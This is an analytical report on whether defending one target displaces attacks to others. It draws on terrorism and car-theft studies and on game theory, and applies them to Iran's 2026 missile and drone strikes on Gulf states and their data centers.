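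Suicide bombings on the Israeli side had become rare by early 2005, when Israel had completed only about half of the barrier, and fell to zero in the last years of the study. Perry and colleagues estimated that attacks of all kinds fell by about 92 a quarter, and deaths by about 54, soon after construction began. These declines exceed the pre-construction averages of 89 attacks and 17 deaths a quarter because Israel began building near the peak of the wave of attacks. Some of the decline would probably have happened anyway.

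The decline also began before any section was in operation. Perry and colleagues describe this as an anticipatory benefit, meaning that attackers reacted to the construction itself. Another possible cause is Operation Defensive Shield, Israel's large military offensive in West Bank cities in spring 2002, which overlapped with the quarter when construction began.

Perry and colleagues found little sign that attacks moved to other places. In the southernmost section, where Israel built no barrier, attacks did not rise when construction started elsewhere. That section had seen fewer than three attacks a quarter before 2002, so it may never have been an attractive alternative. Attacks also did not rise in the other sections they tested when construction took place next door. The benefits spread to the Palestinian side, where attacks fell substantially.

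The barrier may have had this effect because it was more than a defense. It came with patrols, checkpoints and surveillance, and the security agency argued that it freed its forces to pursue attackers before they struck. Such pursuit weakens a group, so it does not displace attacks as defense can. Perry and colleagues consider it a mistake to separate the barrier from these operations, so their results cannot show what a purely defensive barrier would have done.

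Perry and colleagues examined the agency's classified threat records and found that the number of specific, immediate threats hardly changed. They concluded that the barrier made attacks harder to carry out but did not reduce the attackers' motivation. A head of Islamic Jihad in the city of Jenin told interrogators that the construction had forced him and a colleague to change targets. This is direct evidence of target displacement, although he gave it in custody to the same agency that supplied the data.

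The section that includes Jerusalem was an exception. Attacks there increased over the long run, and attackers turned to stabbings and gasoline bombs. Many Palestinians in the area could cross into Israel freely, and a knife is easier to get past a checkpoint than a gun or explosives. Perry and colleagues call this adaptation rather than displacement, because the people who carried out these simple attacks probably had not organized the suicide bombings.

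The increase was large enough to change the result for the whole barrier. When Jerusalem is included, the estimate is about 12 more attacks a quarter in the long run than before construction, but the margin of error is so wide that attacks could have stayed the same or fallen sharply. Without Jerusalem, attacks fell sharply in the long run. Deaths fell and stayed lower in both cases.

### Evidence from ordinary crime

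Perry and colleagues expected little displacement because criminologists have seldom found much of it. They cite a review by Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) of 102 studies of measures that made crime harder, riskier or less rewarding at particular places. The review found no evidence of displacement in 68 of the studies and diffusion of benefits in 39.

The usual explanation is that offenders depend on places they know, and some would rather steal less than learn a new one. Some measures also remove the reward. After a sudden wave of driver robberies in the 1970s, American bus companies stopped giving change and had drivers drop fares into locked safes, and the robberies declined.

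These results may not carry over to terrorists, who have stronger motives than most thieves. Perry and colleagues reply that even strongly motivated acts depend on opportunity. Total suicides in England and Wales fell substantially when household gas became less toxic, so many people who could no longer use gas did not turn to another method. This shows that displacement is not inevitable even when motives are strong, but it is weaker evidence about an organization that can spend months looking for another way to attack.

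A finding of no displacement also depends on where researchers look. Researchers who check only the surrounding streets will miss a burglar who moves to another town or takes up fraud. The 68 studies that found no evidence of displacement therefore set no firm upper limit on how much occurred.

### Why the findings differ

Most of the studies were able to detect only certain kinds of displacement.

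| Study | Attacks counted | Where displacement could appear | Displacement found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enders and Sandler | Transnational attacks worldwide, 1968–1988 | Other types of attack, by any group | Yes, to hostage-taking and assassination |
| Dugan and colleagues | Hijackings worldwide, 1931–2003 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hsu | Attacks in the Global Terrorism Database | Other weapons, targets and types of attack | None in most cases |
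| University at Albany | Attacks on aviation and US diplomatic targets, 1970–2001 | Deadlier attacks on the same targets | None |
| Perry and colleagues | Attacks from the West Bank, 1999–2011 | Other sections, the Palestinian side and other weapons | Little, apart from new methods near Jerusalem |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a substitute. Perry and colleagues see no evidence that screening led terrorists to bomb airliners instead of hijacking them. They point out that hijackers wanted live passengers to bargain with, whereas bombers want to kill them. Enders and Sandler found a shift toward kidnappings and sieges, which also produce hostages. The two findings are compatible, because a hijacker who can no longer board a plane with a gun can still get hostages by kidnapping but not by bombing.

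It also matters whether a study uses worldwide totals or data on particular groups. Perry and colleagues object that Enders and Sandler treat terrorist organizations as if they were closely connected around the world. If they are not connected, one group's kidnappings cannot replace another's hijackings. Enders and Sandler argue that many groups were connected because they trained together, shared enemies and copied one another's tactics. Data on individual groups would miss a change in tactics that passed from one group to another, but they are better evidence that the same attackers switched.

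Any count of attacks is also incomplete. Enders and Sandler's source excluded Palestinian attacks inside Israel that harmed no foreigners, so a group that replaced an international hijacking with such an attack would seem to have become less active. The Global Terrorism Database lists 1,236 attacks for Israel in the period for which the security agency recorded 17,706. The database also leaves out plots that the police stopped or the attackers abandoned. If a displaced attack fails at the planning stage, researchers who rely on these records will underestimate how often attackers switched.

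In 2003, an al-Qaeda cell in Turkey decided against attacking the well-defended US embassy and attacked a less protected British consulate instead, according to START. This case of displacement is known because there was evidence about the attackers' choice. Attack statistics would count the consulate bombing without linking it to the embassy's defenses.

Attackers can also take longer to adapt than a study lasts. Metal detectors cannot detect plastic guns or bottles of flammable liquid, and hijackers eventually used both. The September 11 hijackers found ways around passenger screening 28 years after it began. A short study can exaggerate an effect too. After the United States bombed Libya in 1986, attacks rose at first and then returned to their earlier level, so a study of only the following months would have found a larger increase than one of several years.

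### A change of method or a change of target

The best-supported finding is that hardening reduces the type of attack it blocks. Hijackings fell sharply after 1973, and Perry and colleagues, who criticize much of Enders and Sandler's work, accept that screening caused the drop.

A change of method is the better supported of the two side effects. Enders and Sandler found that after embassies were hardened, attacks shifted from seizing the building to assassinating staff outside it. Perry and colleagues, who expected little displacement of any kind, found that attacks around Jerusalem shifted from guns to knives and gasoline bombs. It is unclear whether the same people switched methods, but a site's defenders face the new attacks either way.

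The evidence for a change of target is weaker and consists mainly of the al-Qaeda cell in Turkey and the Islamic Jihad leader's statement. Statistical tests along the barrier found almost no movement from one section to another. The shift from hijacking to kidnapping is inconclusive because it changed both the method and the target.

None of these studies examined attacks by states, which have a wider choice of weapons and can hit more distant targets. A patron that puts air defenses around a data center therefore has good reason to expect attempts to hack or sabotage the same site. The studies are much less useful for predicting whether missile attacks will shift to other sites.

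## Does protection in one country send attackers to another?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States and the European Union tightened security on their own territory, but many of the countries where Americans and Europeans lived and worked could not afford to do the same. If attackers look for the least protected targets, attacks on Western people and property should have moved to those countries. This situation is the closest parallel in terrorism research to a patron that defends data centers in some countries and not in others. Two groups of researchers tested the prediction and reached opposite conclusions.

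### Where attacks went after September 11

Enders and Sandler's *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography* (2005) counts attacks per quarter by region and by country income, using a chronology of more than 12,500 transnational attacks from 1968 to 2003. It has separate counts for attacks on American people or property and for attacks that killed or injured someone. As in their work on metal detectors, the model predicts each count from earlier ones, but it has two variables for September 11, one for a temporary jump in that quarter and one for any lasting change.

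Attacks in general did not move to poor countries. Low-income countries averaged 33.1 attacks a quarter in the nine quarters before September 11 and 26.3 in the nine quarters after, while the average in high-income countries rose from 5.6 to 12.9. Rich countries had suffered so few attacks beforehand that few could have been displaced.

Attacks on American targets that killed or injured someone were an exception, rising from 2.6 to 9.4 a quarter worldwide. Low-income countries accounted for 4.8 of that increase of 6.8. These attacks took place outside the United States, so Enders and Sandler concluded that Americans had become safer at home but not abroad.

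The change by region was clearer. The table gives the average number of attacks per quarter on American targets in the nine quarters before and after September 11.

| Region | All attacks, before | All attacks, after | Attacks with casualties, before | Attacks with casualties, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, Central and South America | 9.2 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Europe | 1.8 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
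| Russia, Ukraine and Central Asia | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Africa (except North Africa) | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 1.3 | 7.6 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Rest of Asia, Australia and New Zealand | 2.0 | 7.6 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

Enders and Sandler interpret this pattern as a transfer of attacks from the Americas and Africa to the Middle East and Asia, and think better security in rich countries is a likely reason. But the first four regions together suffered only about 1.5 attacks with casualties a quarter before September 11, and the Middle East and Asia gained 6.8 a quarter afterward. So most of the increase can't have replaced attacks already happening elsewhere. It could have replaced attacks that terrorists would have carried out in the United States after 2001 if security had stayed the same, but nobody can count those.

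The wars that followed September 11 are another possible cause. The US invasions of Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003 created new grievances and brought more Americans within reach of local groups. The chronology leaves out roadside bombs against coalition troops in Iraq but includes kidnappings of foreign workers there. Enders and Sandler also had almost no data on how much countries spent on security. Their variable for September 11 therefore captures the effects of both the wars and the defenses.

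Distance may matter more than income. In 1987, Europe suffered 43 attacks of Middle Eastern origin. Enders and Sandler expected that closer scrutiny of Middle Eastern travelers after 2001 would lead groups to attack Western targets nearer home, where they had supporters and did not need to cross a guarded border. Saudi Arabia, for example, which is rich by regional standards, suffered attacks after 2001.

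### Why a longer study found no displacement

In *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (2018), Hsu, McDowall and Bob Edward Vásquez tested whether hardening inside the United States had reduced attacks there but increased attacks on American targets abroad between 1994 and 2013. As in the study of metal detectors, they used a vector autoregression, this time with separate counts of attacks inside the country and attacks on American targets abroad. Both counts fell significantly after September 11, according to a summary by START, so the researchers rejected the displacement hypothesis.

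Their explanation is that most foreign groups hostile to the United States are involved in conflicts at home and mainly attack local targets. Only a few have ever attacked in another country. Tighter American security did not affect what most of these groups were doing, so they had no attacks to move to other countries.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. Enders and Sandler found a lasting rise in attacks with casualties. They also estimated a lasting rise of 7 a quarter in all attacks on American targets worldwide, but it was not statistically significant. Hsu and colleagues counted attacks of every kind, so a shift to fewer but deadlier attacks would appear in their results as a decline.

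Attacks on American targets abroad did become deadlier. In a second study, published in 2020, Hsu and colleagues found that 23 percent of these attacks killed someone before October 2001 and about 64 percent did afterward, according to START. At those rates, the number of fatal attacks fell only if the total number of attacks fell by more than 64 percent. Leaving out Iraq and Afghanistan shrank the increase in the fatal share from 41 percentage points to about 18, so the two wars explain much of it.

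The studies also differ in where and when they could detect a shift. Hsu and colleagues combined all countries outside the United States, so a shift from Latin America to the Middle East would not change their total. Enders and Sandler's data end in 2003. If attacks abroad rose for two or three years and then declined, their study would show an increase, but a study with data to 2013 might show a fall.

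Neither study measured defenses directly. Both compared the years before and after a single date, and after that date the United States also pursued the groups that had attacked it. That pursuit could explain some of the decline that Hsu and colleagues found.

The explanation that most groups had no attacks to move fits states less well, because a state with long-range missiles or capable hackers can reach data centers in several countries.

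### The Istanbul bombings

In November 2003, militants trained by al-Qaeda bombed two synagogues in Istanbul and, five days later, the British consulate and the Turkish headquarters of HSBC, a British bank. The four truck bombs killed 58 people and wounded 750, according to NBC News' *Al-Qaeda's hand in Istanbul plot*. START reports the political scientist Matthew Kroenig's account, in which the cell chose the consulate over the better-defended US embassy.

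The best-known version of the story reached the public through several intermediaries. The columnist Thomas Friedman wrote in December 2003, in a piece reposted by DefenceTalk, that a captured suspect had reportedly told Turkish police that the group was interested in the new US consulate but found it so secure that "they don't let birds fly" there. The Americans had moved to this walled compound on the edge of the city about six months earlier, from a building a short walk from the British consulate. Friedman later explained, in a passage reposted as *where birds dont fly* (2009), that he had heard the suspect's account from a senior American diplomat, who was relaying what Turkish security officials had said.

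Other accounts name different targets:

- CBS News reported a police description of one suspect's interrogation. Osama bin Laden had first suggested Incirlik, an air base in Turkey used by American forces, or American or Israeli ships at the port of Mersin, but security made both too difficult. The suspect had learned this from accomplices.
- The Turkish indictment of 69 people listed Incirlik and an Israeli passenger ship among the intended targets, according to StrategyPage's *Balkans* (2004).
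- The Jamestown Foundation's *El Kaide Turka* adds the US embassy and consulate to the targets that the cell found too well guarded. Its source for this part of the story seems to be a Turkish newspaper article from the day after the second bombings, when investigators had had little time to question anyone.
- Avi Dichter, who headed Israel's security service, said the bombers had planned to attack the Israeli consulate and changed their minds after seeing its security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Consulate Was Target in Istanbul, Official Says*.

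Most of these accounts agree that the cell gave up on better-guarded targets, but they disagree about which ones. The evidence is better for Incirlik than for the US embassy, because both the police account and the indictment mention the base. Nearly all the information comes from suspects in custody or from security officials, who had reason to credit their own precautions. START treats the case as illustrative. It gives a support score of 2 to the claim that terrorists are less likely to attack when success is less likely, and a score of 9 to the claim that metal detectors and more police at airports reduce hijackings.

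Even if every detail is true, the cell switched targets within Turkey, passing over one country's property and hitting another's. The equivalent for data centers would be an adversary that avoids a defended American-owned site and strikes a British-owned one in the same host country. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Phase shift' in terror's war on West* suggested that heavy security in Britain made an attack on British interests in Istanbul more attractive, which would be displacement across a border. But in all the accounts of the planning, the cell was choosing among targets in Turkey, and none suggests that it ever considered Britain.

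### What thieves did when they could see the protection

Car theft offers a cleaner test of displacement, because Ford chose which cars to protect for reasons that had little to do with crime. To sell more cars, it put Lojack, a hidden tracking device, in some models in four Mexican states and advertised which ones had it. Before then, thefts of those models had not been rising faster than thefts of others. Patron states, by contrast, tend to defend the host countries most at risk.

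Gonzalez-Navarro found that about 18 percent of the prevented thefts moved to other states. In unprotected states within about 320 kilometers of a protected one, the risk of theft for those models rose by 156 percent. Farther away, the estimated increases were smaller and not statistically significant.

Gonzalez-Navarro could not simply compare protected states with unprotected ones, because the device had changed the number of thefts in both. A patron faces the same problem. Suppose A and B would each suffer ten attacks without any defenses. After the patron defends A, A suffers five attacks and B suffers 13. Comparing the two hosts suggests that the defenses prevented eight attacks on A. In fact they prevented five attacks on A, and the alliance as a whole suffered only two fewer. Gonzalez-Navarro therefore compared thefts in each state with that state's own earlier record. His estimate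 of the increase in theft risk for the same car models in unprotected states depends on how he accounts for existing trends. The increase is 31 percent without trends, 63 percent with straight-line trends and 52 percent with curved trends. The 18 percent figure comes from the version with curved trends. As a check, he used the most distant states as a comparison group, on the assumption that the device had not affected them, and again got 52 percent.

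### What happened when thieves could not see it

In the United States, thieves could not tell which cars had Lojack tracking devices, so every car in a covered city became riskier to steal. Auto theft fell by 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in the Los Angeles area after Lojack arrived, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997). Theft rates can fall for many reasons, but Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three devices installed in central cities prevented one theft a year. Other types of crime changed little, so thieves do not seem to have switched to burglary or robbery.

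Hiding the device was probably only one reason for the decline. Lojack doesn't stop a thief from driving a car away, but it leads the police to the car. Arrests were three times as likely when a stolen car had the device, and in Los Angeles it helped the police break up 53 workshops that dismantled stolen cars for sale. It works more like tracing an attack to its source than like an interceptor. But the Mexican device also led trackers to stolen cars, and some thefts still moved elsewhere, so visibility probably explains at least part of the difference between the two countries.

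Mexico also provides evidence on protection that is only partly visible. Ford paid for the first year of tracking, and owners could then renew for about $100 a year. Only 60 percent did, and thieves could not tell which cars still had the service. The device reduced the risk of theft by 51 percent in a car's first year on the road and by 44 percent in its second, so the owners who stopped paying kept most of the benefit. A patron might achieve something similar if an adversary knew which group of sites it protected but not which of them had working interceptors at any given time.

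Visible defenses encourage overspending, but hidden ones have the opposite effect because most of their benefit goes to other people. Ayres and Levitt found that Lojack owners and their insurers received less than 10 percent of the total benefit. Someone who would save only $100 will not pay $200 for a device, even if it prevents $1,000 of losses overall.

### Why countries buy too many shields

In *Counterterrorism*, Arce and Sandler (2005) studied how countries threatened by the same terrorist group choose between defending themselves and acting against the group. They concluded that governments tend to choose defense even when they would all be better off acting against the group.

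A made-up example with two hosts, A and B, shows why. A shield costs its owner 2 and prevents 5 of damage to that owner's host, but shifts 4 of damage to the other host. Acting against the threat costs 5 and prevents 3 of damage at each host. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B buys a shield | B does nothing | B acts against the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A buys a shield** | −1, −1 | 3, −4 | 6, −6 |
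| **A does nothing** | −4, 3 | 0, 0 | 3, −2 |
| **A acts against the threat** | −6, 6 | −2, 3 | 1, 1 |

A shield is A's best choice whatever B does. If B buys one, for example, A gets −1 with a shield, −4 if it does nothing and −6 if it acts against the threat. B faces the same choice, so both hosts buy shields and each ends up with −1. Both would have been better off with no shields, and better still if both had acted against the threat. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

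The result depends on how much damage moves. In the example, a shield prevents 5 units of damage at one host, but 4 of them, or 80 percent, move to the other. If only 18 percent moved, as in the estimate for Mexican car thefts, 0.9 units would move. If both hosts had shields, each would then get 5 − 2 − 0.9 = 2.1, more than the 1 it would get if they acted against the threat together. With these numbers, two shields are worse than none only if more than 60 percent of the damage moves.

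The order of decisions also matters. In Sandler and Siqueira's model, when one country moves first and the other responds, the first has a reason to spend less on defense, because it expects the other to respond to any increase by spending more too. But it also has a reason to do less against the terrorists, because it expects the other to make up some of the difference. Moving in sequence therefore tends to reduce overspending on defense but worsen the shortage of offensive action.

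A government responsible for both places would consider the harm that protecting one does to the other. Gonzalez-Navarro makes this argument for car theft and suggests that states should coordinate, or that a higher level of government should take over. Enders and Sandler see a similar need for countries to strengthen the weakest among them, but they expect many to wait for the main targets of terrorism to pay. A patron can act as such a government for its allies' data centers if it cares about the losses of the hosts it does not defend.

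Acting against a state is harder than acting against a terrorist group. A host that strikes a state's missile launchers risks a war, in which it could lose far more than the 5 in the example. The state might also retaliate against the other host. If that retaliation did more than 3 of damage, A's action would leave B worse off, as A's shield does.

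## What did Iran's attacks on the Gulf states in 2026 show?

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against Israel and all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC): Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar and Oman. American forces helped these states shoot down Iranian missiles and drones. Iran damaged data centers in two of them and could have attacked others, so the war resembles the example of hosts A and B more closely than anything in the terrorism research does. There is good data on where Iran's weapons went, but much less on why Iran chose those targets.

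### Attacks and threats against data centers

On March 1, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers. Amazon said drones "directly struck" two of them in the UAE and another landed near the third, in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from fire suppression caused further damage. Amazon divides each cloud region into separate zones so that customers can keep running if one fails, but the drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The same article cites Uptime Institute, a data center research firm, which called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

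On March 31, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, named 18 companies as military targets. IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* lists them, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Palantir and the Emirati AI company G42, as well as JP Morgan, Tesla and Boeing. Amazon, which Iran had already attacked, was not among them. The Guard accused American technology companies of helping to find people to assassinate, and threatened to retaliate against one of the companies' facilities for each further assassination.

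The Guard then claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai and an Amazon data center in Bahrain. IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* could not verify either claim. Dubai's media office first called the Oracle report "fake news", according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*, but said a day later that debris from an interception had fallen on the front of Oracle's building. CGTN's *Debris hits Oracle building in Dubai Internet City, no injuries reported* (2026) reports that the office described the damage as limited. If the office's account is right, Dubai's air defenses caused the damage by accident. Falling shrapnel also damaged seven power lines in Kuwait, according to an article for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, by Cafiero, who runs the consultancy Gulf State Analytics. Iran may therefore not have aimed at some of the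 damaged sites.

In early April, the Guard released a video threatening the "complete and utter annihilation" of Stargate UAE, the first phase of the planned 5 GW campus. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that Iran said it would strike if the United States went ahead with threatened attacks on Iranian civilian infrastructure. A ceasefire began a few days later. Iran was using the site as leverage, and the site was useful for that because it was valuable, whether or not anyone defended it. In October, *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet PressTV, extended the warning to all American data centers in the region and to undersea cables.

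At the end of April, Amazon expected its damaged UAE cloud region to take several months to recover, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On September 15, it announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had already moved to other regions using backups or copies, and that Amazon said it was replacing the damaged equipment. The damage in Bahrain affected several zones at once, which Amazon had not designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

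Amazon reported only one damaged site in Bahrain in early March, but by September it had still been unable to restart several sites there, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). Iran therefore probably did more damage in Bahrain after March 1, as its Revolutionary Guard claimed. If so, it attacked Amazon's sites there again.

### Did Israel's defenses send the attacks to the Gulf?

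By March 25, Iran had launched 4,391 missiles and drones at the GCC states (83 percent of the total) and 930 at Israel (17 percent), according to figures that Toumi, a journalist in the region, attributes to the GCC's secretary-general. The table combines these figures with the breakdown by country in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Launched 83% of Missiles and Drones at the Gulf* (2026) and a later count by the consultancy Horizon Insights, published in Jalal's *83% of Iran-Linked Attacks Struck Arab States* (2026).

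| Target | Missiles and drones to March 25 | Share of these | Drones to April 7 | Missiles to April 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 2,156 | 41% | 2,221 | 546 |
| Kuwait | 791 | 15% | 803 | 365 |
| Saudi Arabia | 723 | 14% | 846 | 85 |
| Bahrain | 429 | 8% | 477 | 188 |
| Qatar | 270 | 5% | 111 | 205 |
| Oman | 22 | under 1% | about 20 | none |
| Israel | 930 | 17% | about 765 | about 590 |

The later count also covers attacks by Iran's allies and attacks on other countries, such as Iraq and Jordan. In that count, Israel's share is still 17 percent, but the GCC's is about 75 percent.

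Israel has some of the densest air defenses in the world, so these shares could mean that its defenses led Iran to attack easier targets. But the shares would look the same if Iran had wanted to attack the Gulf anyway.

In June 2025, Israel and Iran fought a 12-day war, which the United States joined near the end. Heiran-Nia and Doroh, also writing for the Stimson Center, say that the war largely bypassed the GCC states. The main exception was an Iranian missile attack on the American air base in Qatar, after the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Israel already had strong air defenses then, but Iran did not attack the Gulf's airports and refineries, so Israel's defenses alone can't explain why Iran did so in 2026. Unlike in 2025, the United States took part from the first day of the 2026 war, and the attack threatened the survival of Iran's government.

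Iran may still have concluded from the earlier war that too few of its weapons got through to Israel, and planned its next campaign around the Gulf. If so, Israel's defenses displaced attacks to the Gulf with a delay of eight months. Iranian planning documents could confirm this, but strike counts cannot.

The range of Iran's weapons accounts for some of the difference. David Des Roches, a defense expert quoted in Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026), said that Iran's short-range missiles had survived the 2025 war untouched. These missiles cannot reach Israel, so the ones that hit the Gulf were not diverted from Israel.

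Displacement from Israel is most plausible for drones, but the effect of Israel's defenses is hard to separate from the effect of distance. Iran relied mainly on long-range attack drones in the first week, according to *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS. Iran could have sent many of them to Israel instead. In Jalal's count, Israel received about 28 percent of the missiles but only 14 percent of the drones. Drones are slow, and on the way to Israel they must cross other countries' airspace, which gives defenders hours to shoot them down. A drone bound for Dubai only has to cross the Gulf.

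American and Israeli bombing may also have raised the Gulf's share, even if Iran's preferences stayed the same, by destroying more of the launchers that can reach Israel than of those that can reach only the Gulf. Jalal offers weak evidence against this. Missiles became a larger part of the fire on Israel after the third week of the war, whereas a steady loss of long-range launchers should have made them a smaller part. Iran may have been saving its missiles earlier, though, so the increase does not rule out heavy launcher losses.

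The simplest explanation is that attacks on the Gulf achieved something that attacks on Israel could not. Chris Doyle of the Council for Arab-British Understanding told Arab News' *GCC received 83% of Iran’s missiles and drones* (2026) that Iran wanted to force the United States to defend a huge range of targets and to make the war economically painful, so that Washington would look for a way out sooner. Jalal similarly interprets the figures as a campaign to disrupt energy markets and the Gulf's economic model. Attacks on Israel have little effect on the price of oil, so Israel is not a close substitute for the Gulf for an adversary with this aim. Iran would probably have attacked the Gulf even if Israel had been poorly defended.

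Iran's plan may not have achieved its aim. Caroline Rose of the New Lines Institute, a think tank, told Arab News that Iran expected the GCC states to press Washington to stop. Instead, Saudi Arabia began to let American forces operate from its territory.

### The host that stopped most drones took the most fire

CSIS counted 1,668 missiles and drones against the UAE from March 1 to March 8, about 55 percent of all those aimed at the Gulf. The UAE would have been an unlikely choice if Iran had been looking for the least defended host. The Emirati defense ministry said it had detected 1,422 drones by March 8 and intercepted 1,342 of them, or 94 percent. It also reported stopping all eight cruise missiles that threatened the country.

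Attacks on the UAE were still useful to Iran despite the high interception rate, because about 80 drones got through in the first nine days of the war. If another host had stopped only 80 percent of drones, 100 drones would have scored 20 hits there, compared with six in the UAE. If Iran cared only about the value of its hits, it would have preferred the UAE as long as a hit there was more than about 3.3 times as valuable as a hit on the other host.

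Iran also gained from drones that defenders intercepted. CSIS describes a campaign meant to make defenders use expensive interceptors on cheap drones, and puts the price of one Patriot interceptor at around $4 million. An adversary with this aim has a reason to keep firing at a well-defended host.

The UAE soon stopped publishing the number of detected drones and missiles it had shot down. Brian Carter of the American Enterprise Institute thought the figures had been helping Iran, since each interception left one fewer interceptor for Iran to worry about. Withholding the figures in effect hid part of the UAE's defenses, which should make it harder for an adversary to choose targets by how well they are defended.

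Analysts offer several other reasons for Iran's focus on the UAE:

- The country is about 60 miles from Iran at its closest point. But CSIS also describes Bahrain and Kuwait as close, and they took far less fire.
- Marwa Maziad of the University of Maryland told Breaking Defense that Iran sees the UAE as the Gulf state most closely aligned with Israel. Bahrain also has diplomatic relations with Israel, and Iran sent it about a fifth as many missiles and drones.
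- American bases explain the choice of weapon better than the number of attacks. Qatar, which hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East, took only 270 missiles and drones by March 25. In the first week, missiles made up 68 percent of the fire on Qatar and 49 percent of the fire on Kuwait, but only about 15 percent of the fire on the UAE and Saudi Arabia. CSIS infers that Iran preferred missiles for military sites and drones for constant, cheap pressure.
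- Cafiero points to the UAE's central place in trade, aviation, finance and energy, which let Iran hurt the world economy by attacking one country.

No single one of these reasons fits every host. The UAE is close to Iran, friendly with Israel, host to foreign forces and the region's commercial hub, so its share of the attacks is not evidence of which of the four mattered most. But its strong air defenses were not enough to send most of Iran's fire elsewhere.

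### Attacks on infrastructure, host by host

Most missiles and drones have no publicly known target, so the counts above are weak evidence of what Iran was trying to hit. The figures below come from a narrower count in *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (2026) by ACLED, an organization that records political violence around the world. They cover attacks by Iran and the groups it backs in Iraq on airports, refineries, data centers and other non-military sites in the GCC states. The first period is the opening phase of the war, the second runs from the ceasefire to a memorandum between Iran and the United States, and the third follows the renewed fighting.

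| Host | Feb. 28 – Apr. 8 | Apr. 9 – June 17 | June 18 – end of July | Total | Intercepted | Caused damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 47 | 2 | 0 | 49 | 9 | 40 |
| Kuwait | 32 | 1 | 10 | 43 | 5 | 38 |
| Bahrain | 27 | 0 | 7 | 34 | 11 | 23 |
| Saudi Arabia | 26 | 0 | 1 | 27 | 18 | 8 |
| Qatar | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Oman | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| All six | 150 | 4 | 18 | 172 | 49 | 122 |

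One attack on Saudi Arabia caused no damage and was not intercepted. The 172 attacks are about 18 percent of all Iranian land attacks that ACLED recorded in these countries.

ACLED's interception figures seem to contradict the UAE's. The UAE's defense ministry reported stopping 94 percent of drones, but ACLED lists an interception in only nine of 49 attacks, or 18 percent. The figures differ partly because ACLED counts attacks, and a single attack can involve many drones. Also, nobody can tell whether a drone shot down over the sea was heading for a refinery or a barracks. The targets of drones that get through are known, so those drones are more likely to appear in a count of attacks on infrastructure. The true interception rate for attacks on infrastructure is therefore probably higher than ACLED's figures imply, but lower than the ministry's figure if Iran aimed its most successful weapons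 at refineries and ports.

Figures for the four most attacked hosts offer some support for the idea that Iran preferred weakly defended targets. Saudi Arabia stopped two-thirds of the attacks on its infrastructure and suffered 27. Bahrain stopped a third and suffered 34. The UAE and Kuwait stopped fewer than a fifth and suffered 49 and 43. But Oman stopped only one attack in eight and suffered the fewest. The pattern appears only if Qatar and Oman are left out, on the grounds that Iran had other reasons to spare two mediators. Four countries are also too few to establish a reliable trend, and heavy attacks may themselves have lowered interception rates by using up interceptors.

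Attacks on infrastructure rose and fell with the intensity of the war. They made up about 19 percent of Iran's attacks on the GCC states both in the first phase and after June 18. If better defenses at military bases had pushed Iran toward refineries and ports, that share should have grown as the war went on.

### Diplomacy as a rival explanation

The clearest shift in attacks from one host to others came after the ceasefire. The UAE suffered 47 of the 150 attacks on infrastructure in the first phase and none of the 18 after June 17. If those 18 had been distributed in the same proportions as the earlier attacks, the UAE would have suffered five or six, Kuwait about four and Bahrain about three. Instead, Kuwait suffered ten and Bahrain seven.

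Luck is unlikely to explain why none of the 18 attacks fell on the UAE. If each had independently had the earlier 31 percent chance of falling there, the probability that none would is about one in 900. Attacks come in waves, so the true probability is higher, but probably still small.

ACLED attributes the change to diplomacy. During the ceasefire, the UAE restored flights and trade with Iran while keeping its relations with the United States and Israel. Qatar and Oman were mediating between Washington and Tehran. Kuwait and Bahrain, which host important American bases, stayed hostile to Iran and carried out attacks on it in early July.

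This explanation fits the theory because restored trade gives Iran something to lose by attacking the UAE, which lowers its net gain from an attack there, just as air defense would. A host can therefore displace attacks onto its neighbors without buying interceptors, and a patron that monitors only air defenses would miss the cause.

Better air defenses are a weaker explanation for the absence of recorded attacks on the UAE. ACLED's total includes intercepted attacks, so better defenses would bring it to zero only if Iran stopped attacking. In March, Iran had kept firing at the UAE for weeks after the country reported stopping 94 percent of drones. A loss of launchers also doesn't explain the drop well. It would reduce attacks on every host within range, and it cannot easily explain why the UAE's share fell to zero while Kuwait's rose.

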